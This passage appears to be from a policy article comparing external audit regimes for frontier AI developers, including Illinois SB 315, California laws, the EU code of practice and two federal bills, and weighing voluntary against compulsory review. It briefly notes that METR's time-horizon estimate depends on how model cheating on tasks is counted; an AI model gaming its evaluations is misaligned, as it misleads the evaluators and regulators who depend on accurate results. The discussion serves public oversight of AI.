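The word "retain" also implies that the developer chooses its auditor. Gujarat also required audits of its factories, and the auditors the factories chose and paid reported only a fraction of the violations. Illinois requires financial independence, but it is hard to see how an auditor can be fully independent of a client that pays its fee and can replace it the next year. Paying auditors from a pooled fund or assigning them at random would address this better than a stricter definition of independence.

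The Illinois law still matters because, from 2028, a large developer cannot avoid an audit by not inviting an auditor, and the auditor can compare what the company did with what it wrote in its framework. Neither the accord nor the California laws guarantee even that.

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months. IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department would verify that the developers were mitigating catastrophic risks, and CAISI would develop standards for evaluation. The assessment would be closer to a safety inspection than Illinois's compliance audit is, and it would happen twice as often.

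As of October, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects under Trump look poor, since he opposes federal legislation of this kind. Duball also quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who dismissed the proposals in an earlier House report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology and called consensus "elusive". The Democrats' victory in the November elections may help supporters of a new bill, but Trump could still veto it.

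The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have IVOs licensed mainly by CAISI audit frontier developers twice a year. In return, Congress would override some state AI laws. People could not sue an IVO over its work unless it had committed wilful misconduct. This immunity might attract more evaluators to a risky business, but it would remove one of the main reasons to be careful. An IVO that negligently missed a serious danger could lose its licence, but would not owe compensation to the people harmed.

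The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What outsiders check | Who checks | From when | Penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Whether internal controls operate as intended | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state designation | AI models and systems | Designated IVOs | Designation by 2028, with some deadlines since moved forward | None for declining an audit |
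| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors | 2029, with some deadlines since moved forward | None for declining an audit, but unregistered auditors may not sell one |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | Systemic risks of a model | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Fines possible since August 2026 | Fines under the AI Act for breaking the law behind the code |
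| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law, including its rules on safety frameworks | An independent auditor that the developer retains | 2028 | Refusing an audit breaks state law |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers | Whether they mitigate catastrophic risks | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | Not in force | None unless it becomes law |

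### Why some people want review to stay voluntary

A law works best when inspectors can measure what it restricts, but AI evaluators often cannot. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could fall well below or well above 100 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. If a law had banned models with time horizons above 100 hours, that counting decision, on which experts disagree, would have determined whether OpenAI could sell its main product. Companies would also have a strong reason to lobby for the method that suited them, and legislators would find it hard to change the method once it was in a statute.

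Kalkar and colleagues favour more independent evaluation, but they warn that criteria differ between states and the federal government, and that a mandate without well-designed institutions is open to capture. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. If a law required more audits than they could perform, less capable firms would do the rest, and the public might not be able to tell their audits from the good ones.

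The severity of this shortage depends on the scope of the duty. If ten frontier developers each release six important models a year, and each model needs a team of ten for four weeks, the evaluations would take 2,400 person-weeks a year, or about 52 people working 46 weeks each. Finding 52 specialists with the right skills and no conflicts of interest would be hard but probably possible by 2028. A duty that covered every company using AI to screen job applicants would require far more specialists.

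Required audits may also be too slow. Developers change their models and safeguards every few weeks, while Illinois's audits will take place once a year. If a problem appears at a random time between annual audits, the next audit will be six months away on average, or three months away if audits take place twice a year. Voluntary evaluators can respond faster. Three investigators examined the Hugging Face attack inside OpenAI within weeks, without waiting for anyone to pass or interpret a law.

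Compulsory review may also make companies less candid. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR's staff desks and laptops and encouraged employees to talk to them. A company that expects its answers to reach a regulator may route every question through its lawyers and hand over only what the law requires. California used OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit, which gives this argument some support. But that happened while outside review was still voluntary, so keeping it voluntary does not remove the fear of being sued. Voluntary review does not guarantee candour either, since OpenAI limited Apollo's conversations with staff.

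### Why others want a duty

If testing is voluntary, a company can decline to invite evaluators when a test would matter most. UK AISI had no recourse, for example, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. A legal duty would also cover developers that have never invited evaluators. These developers may be more dangerous than the companies that take part, because a company with poor safeguards has more to fear from a test.

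A duty that covers every developer also keeps a careful company from losing ground to its competitors, because all of them have to wait. At present, a company that delays a launch for a month of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its general pledge to pause, but that reason supports a common rule at least as much as it supports weaker promises. However, a rule in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, so the risk of falling behind would shift from companies to countries. Trump made this a central concern when he presented the accord, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS.

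Voluntary review also lets the company choose its judge. A law could take this choice away from the developer, but Illinois's appears not to.

Voluntary tests also give nobody the power to stop a release. This is the most important gap, and mandatory audits do not close it. A developer subject to SB 315 could launch several models between two annual audits. If legislators want evaluators to be able to prevent a catastrophe, they also have to give some official the power to act on the findings in time, a power the European Commission has. Otherwise they have to rely on improvised measures such as the export controls that froze two Anthropic models in June.

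Some industries are already subject to compulsory outside inspection. Charnock and colleagues cite American laws that provide for inspectors at nuclear power plants, banks and meat producers, whose operators also have trade secrets and want to avoid delays. Kalkar and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent for access to confidential data. It requires researchers who want data from large online platforms to show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and it allows a platform to propose an alternative. A similar procedure would let an AI developer protect its model architecture without letting it decide what evidence an evaluator needs.

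These examples show that compulsory access can work in other industries, though bank and meat inspectors have had decades to learn what to look for. Evaluators of frontier AI are still developing many of their methods, and a model they test may be obsolete within months.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. Supporters and opponents of a duty disagree about whether today's tests are accurate enough to justify delaying a model, whether companies would tell compulsory inspectors less than they tell invited ones, and whether the supply of evaluators would grow if the law created a steady demand for them. Illinois's audits will provide evidence on the last two points after 2028, especially if researchers can compare them with the access the same companies give voluntarily. The accord will provide some evidence sooner. The case for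 leaving review to the industry will be stronger if all six companies have credible auditors in January, and weaker if several have none or have hired firms that hold large contracts with other parts of the company.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence because they concern how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Suppose that holding back a safe model does society 1 unit of harm, through lost medical research and other benefits, and that releasing a dangerous one does 20. If the chance that a model is dangerous is *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from waiting and 20*p* from release. Waiting is better when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Someone who puts the harm of releasing a dangerous model at 100 units should wait when *p* is above about 1%. Two officials who understand the test and agree that a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous would therefore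 make opposite decisions if one put that harm at 20 units and the other at 100.

People also disagree about who has the right to make this decision. A developer can argue that it knows its model best and that officials who cannot measure the danger should not control the product. Trump has expressed a version of this view, telling reporters it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. But the people a cyberattack or epidemic would harm have not agreed to the risk and do not share in the profits. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says the costs of developers' unsafe decisions are "borne by the American people", and he wants legal liability and regulation to change this.

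Voters seem willing to accept some delay. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. People answering a poll don't have to choose between a specific delay and a specific benefit, so the figure is better evidence of distrust in self-regulation than of support for any particular law.

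Without waiting for better tests, legislators could require frontier developers to admit a qualified evaluator they did not choose, and require the evaluator to publish what it tested, what it found and what it could not assess. The law would not need to set a pass mark, so an unreliable measurement alone could not cause a safe model to be banned. Officials could add limits for particular dangers once evaluators could measure them reliably. The requirements would deal with developers that refuse evaluation or pick their own evaluators, but a developer could still release a model after a bad report unless a regulator had the power to stop it.
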